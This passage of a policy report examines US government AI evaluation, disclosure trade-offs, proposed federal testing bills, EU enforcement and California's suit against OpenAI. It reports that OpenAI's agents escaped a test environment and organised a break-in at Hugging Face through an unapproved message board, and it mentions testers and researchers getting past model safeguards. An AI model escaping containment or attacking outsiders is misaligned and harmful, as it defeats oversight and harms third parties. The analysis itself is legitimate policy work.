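- NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, in November 2024;
- NIST's report on OpenAI's o1, in December 2024;
- NIST's report on three DeepSeek models, in September 2025;
- CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025;
- CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

Five out of 40 is 12.5%, but the total was more than 40, so the share was slightly lower. The table uses an assumed total of 41 to 49, since an agency with 50 evaluations would probably have said so.

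| What counts as an evaluation | Number with a public report | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Each testing project, whoever made the model | 5 | 10–12% |
| Each main model tested | 7 | 14–17% |
| Only models from developers with agreements | 2 | 4–5% |
| Only projects since the centre became CAISI | 3 | 6–7% |

The best estimate is therefore about one in eight, with a plausible range from 4% to 17%. The government probably meant to include the centre's work from before June 2025, since it treats CAISI as the same body under a new name. If CAISI counted only tests of its partners' models since that date, the share would be zero.

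The count leaves out some borderline cases. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, but NIST described this as a pilot to learn how to run joint tests. Including it would raise the best estimate to 12–15%. The count also excludes announcements and company posts that describe particular security flaws without reporting a full evaluation.

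CAISI may also have counted several tests of one model separately, such as tests of an early version and a later one. In that case, 40 evaluations could cover far fewer than 40 models. The public can still learn something about models that never had their own report, because one chart in CAISI's DeepSeek V4 Pro report uses results from 35 models.

CAISI has since published reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, bringing the total to eight. Dividing eight by 40 would not give the share of evaluations it has published, because it has presumably completed more unpublished evaluations since May and does not appear to have announced a new count. Tech Jacks Solutions wrongly described all of the 40-plus evaluations as pre-deployment tests. NIST's statement also covers testing after release.

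### What more disclosure would cost

Publishing everything would spoil CAISI's private tests and help some attackers. For example, criminals could copy a jailbreak that the developer had not yet blocked.

Biology results are especially hard for outsiders to establish. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings from either of the 2024 joint tests, while the US institute published its own in general terms. For example, NIST reported that giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet specialist biology software sometimes let it outperform human experts on research questions. The two governments made different choices about what to publish on the same model, so there is no obvious line between safe and dangerous disclosure.

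Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. A report on an unreleased model would reveal to competitors that the model exists and roughly how good it is. Publishing after release would mostly avoid this, though competitors could still use a poor result in their marketing. Developers can also stop cooperating if they dislike what CAISI publishes, and the centre would then learn less about their next models.

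In 2024, NIST published detailed results for one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Both companies kept working with the centre, which is mildly reassuring. But those models were much less capable than today's, so publishing the results was less risky.

The safest improvement would be for CAISI to publish a list of completed evaluations. For each released model, it could give the testing dates, the kinds of risk it examined and whether it tested a version with reduced safeguards. Criminals would gain little from this, and outsiders could tell whether the government had tested a model before its launch. NIST could also publish the testing agreements with commercial details removed, since its slides already disclose several of the main terms.

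Overall scores are riskier to publish but often more useful. In their Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the best two models in earlier tests had completed a simulated network attack in six and seven out of ten attempts, but did not name the models. Companies can use these scores to judge how urgently they need better defences. Withholding the names avoids directing criminals to a particular product, although experts could probably guess them.

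UK AISI has also published broader comparisons. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Network defenders can use that trend to plan, and the summary does not explain how to carry out an attack.

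CAISI can also publish its methods while keeping the results private. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 had ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. Those details help outsiders judge whether the testing was thorough enough to reveal what the model could do.

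Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for going further, with public, standardised safety tests whose results people can interpret. Taylor, who set up the centre at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, points to mathematics, where outsiders can check an AI system's proof without trusting its developer. Public tests would let outsiders check released models in a similar way. Outsiders still couldn't run the tests on unreleased models, and CAISI would also need to keep some tests private.

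Software may eventually make those private tests easier to check. CAISI's project with OpenMined uses PySyft, which lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. An independent auditor might use such a tool to confirm that a published score matches CAISI's confidential records, but would still need to know what the test contained to judge whether it measured the right danger.

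## Should testing before release be required by law?

The 2026 cases support making some testing compulsory more strongly than they support requiring government approval for every release. A law could cover every leading developer and set rules that officials must follow to stop a model. Pre-release testing alone would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was running a test.

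A testing law could require developers to test their own models and publish the results, require them to hire outside evaluators, or forbid a release until officials approve it. The bills before Congress in December 2026 differ mainly in which of these they would require and how much proof officials would need to block a model.

### The case for keeping it voluntary

Officials can set up or change a voluntary programme in weeks. Trump gave agencies 60 days to write the August framework, and they finished it roughly on time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December, three months after the September accord, to hire external safety auditors.

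A law would take longer to have any effect. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the main House bill on frontier safety, would give officials 180 days to write the first rules and large developers at least a year before their first audit. Most of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect after 18 months. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable in the five months to November 2026, so rules written for one generation of models could take effect several generations later.

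Statutes can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure Biden chose in 2023. Training methods are becoming more efficient, so a developer may be able to build a dangerous model without reaching that threshold. The bill would let officials raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it. The NSA can update its classified benchmark whenever hacking methods change, though outsiders can't tell whether it does.

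The White House presents its approach as working "hand-in-hand with American industry", as JURIST reported in June. Developers know their models best, and cooperation lets testers draw on that knowledge, as they did when Anthropic explained its filters to them. A company required by law to submit its models might share only the minimum and have lawyers supervise its other dealings with the testers.

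This argument has been weaker since June. Companies have kept submitting models for testing despite the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which suggests that the government can use some compulsion without ending their cooperation.

The administration's other main argument, which David Sacks used against the unsigned May order, is competition with China. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as an American model released four months earlier. As a rough estimate, a law that delayed every American release by 30 days would shorten that lead by about a quarter if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

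But American companies could keep working on their next models during the review, and the voluntary framework already gives officials up to 30 days. Competition with China is therefore a stronger argument against a licensing process with no deadline than against a short compulsory test.

### What the voluntary system can miss

Developers can decline to take part in testing, and Meta still has no announced testing agreement. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, complained that Trump's June order lets companies release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review". In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. In the letter, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible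 Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

A company could withhold a model from CAISI, though there is no public report of this happening so far. The risk is greater with a new developer that has no reputation in Washington to protect, or with a company rushing to catch up.

Under the order, the voluntary review covers only hacking ability, and it reportedly leaves out open models. The NSA's director both helps set the standard and applies it. If Congress chose to, it could write a statute that covers other risks, such as chatbots providing plans for terrorist attacks, as they did for federal investigators.

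Thirty days may be too short to find some weaknesses, but longer testing did not always produce better results in the 2026 cases. British testers often got past GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours, while much longer testing of Fable 5 missed the method that Amazon's researchers soon found. Compulsory testing would not by itself give testers more time or skill, and CAISI would need a much larger budget to test every frontier model thoroughly.

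A later president could also end the voluntary system as quickly as Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement, because no statute protects CAISI or its agreements.

The voluntary system also leaves companies exposed, because it doesn't limit what officials can do with a bad test result. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, called existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). That description fits the June restriction, when Anthropic got a few hours' notice and no hearing. A testing law with clear procedures could protect the public while also giving developers some protection from officials.

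### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. Trahan has since produced a revised version, but the details below come from the July text unless otherwise stated.

Under the bill, developers would assess their own models, and outsiders would check the larger companies' work. The bill does not require a government test before release. A company's duties would depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

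| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a government-licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

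The licensed evaluators would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risks enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh them. This is hard because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

In a question-and-answer document on an earlier draft of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private evaluators are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". However, they would depend on AI companies for their fees. To address this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and would let officials revoke the licence of an evaluator that approved inadequate safety measures. But it would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed, which would remove one reason to be careful.

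The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

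The secretary could first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request and show "adequate evidence" for the order. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only after making a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

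If this law had been in force in June, Lutnick would have had to describe the disaster he feared. Anthropic could have used a hearing to present its evidence that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. But the model might not have returned any sooner, because the licence requirement lasted 18 days and a provisional order could last 45. During that time, a court could hear only constitutional objections to the order.

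The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out another export control order based on such a risk, though officials might still argue that they were acting for a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

The bill would have made more difference after the July break-in. Loss of control over a model counts as a serious incident, so OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). But the reports would be confidential, and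 the department's annual report to Congress would contain only anonymised, combined information, so Hugging Face might still have had to find out for itself.

The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, has not formally joined the new version, possibly because of this change, though Trahan says they are still talking.

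### The other proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Its sponsors have not formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The 269-page draft also covers jobs, cybersecurity and research.

The draft would require developers to publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models. Private evaluators licensed by CAISI would audit them, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains. Each violation could cost a developer $1 million. It is unclear whether the draft would let officials block a model.

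Some in industry disliked the draft's audits and data-sharing rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years.

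Anthropic quietly circulated its own draft AI safety bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

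Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, but under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to convince a court before they could act, according to The Next Web. The draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

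In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim is plausible, since Lutnick restricted Fable 5 without going to court. But someone who thinks the June order was a mistake could see the added difficulty as an advantage. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June.

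Two tougher bills appeared in early December. Beyer, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) published draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved.

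Rep. Sara Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the current proposals but worry about its 18-month delay, which would not apply to emergency orders. Staffing could be just as serious a problem, because CAISI would need many more people to keep teams inside several companies at once.

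Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the evaluations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called for independent monitors at every company, pointing to Congress's failure to regulate social media.

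| Proposal | Who must test | Who evaluates | What the government could block | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, under their own frameworks | Independent auditors, and licensed evaluators for the largest companies | Models that the commerce secretary finds pose an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | July text overrides new state duties; the revision keeps stronger state laws |
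| Great American AI Act draft | Developers, who publish safety reports | Evaluators licensed by CAISI | Unclear | Overridden for three years on model development |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers, who must accept periodic outside evaluation | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Models that officials show a court pose an imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Some laws overridden, with the wording under revision |
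| SAFE AI Act draft | The government, inside companies | Government evaluators | Models that the commerce secretary considers unacceptably dangerous under federal standards | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Developers seeking approval | Independent organisations | Any advanced model without approval | Stronger state laws remain |

Of these, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the July break-in, because it covers models before internal use and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. But OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, so a law requiring more testing would also need rules on isolating the models.

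Senators have discussed other approaches. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that negotiators were considering a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were meeting it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

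A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would make government testing compulsory. The Energy Department would run adversarial tests on AI models, and the bill would ban the release of any covered model whose developer did not take part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress has not passed the bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

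### Europe's compulsory system

The European Union already requires developers to test their most powerful models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Since August 2025, developers have had to evaluate and red-team these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

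The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or have independent experts do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. At the FRONTIER Act's usual maximum of $1 million per violation per day, a single violation would have to continue for well over a year to cost as much.

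The European system is compulsory, but a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval. The Commission steps in when it sees a problem. The law also applies to foreign companies, including Chinese ones, that supply models in Europe, and it does not exempt the most powerful open models.

The Commission's first known use of its new powers concerns the agents' break-ins. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

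This is much slower than Lutnick's order against Fable 5, but the Commission at least has a procedure for demanding answers after an incident.

The Commission's powers may also have a gap, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. If they are right, the law could force a company to test a finished model but do little about agents that escape during development. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether compelling companies has made them less open with European officials.

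### California's lawsuit and the role of the states

Several states have passed AI laws while Congress debates. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do and don't set up anything like CAISI's testing.

States can also go to court. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

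A lawsuit can uncover information that a voluntary system does not. California's lawyers can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over internal records, which might show what executives knew about the risk and when. If the state wins, other developers will have a financial reason to secure their own test environments. The case could also help establish what counts as an adequate safeguard, a question the September accord leaves to the companies.

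But the state sued four months after the break-in, and the case could take years. OpenAI can argue that nobody could have foreseen agents organising an attack through an unapproved message board. A court in one state is also poorly placed to decide how every developer should test its models, and it won't have the classified knowledge that federal testers can use.

Federal legislation could limit what states do next. The July FRONTIER Act would bar them from adding their own reporting duties for catastrophic risks, but they could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. A lawsuit based on ordinary negligence or consumer protection rules could therefore probably go ahead. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the confidential federal incident reports, and might then hear about the next break-in within days, without waiting for the company to announce it.
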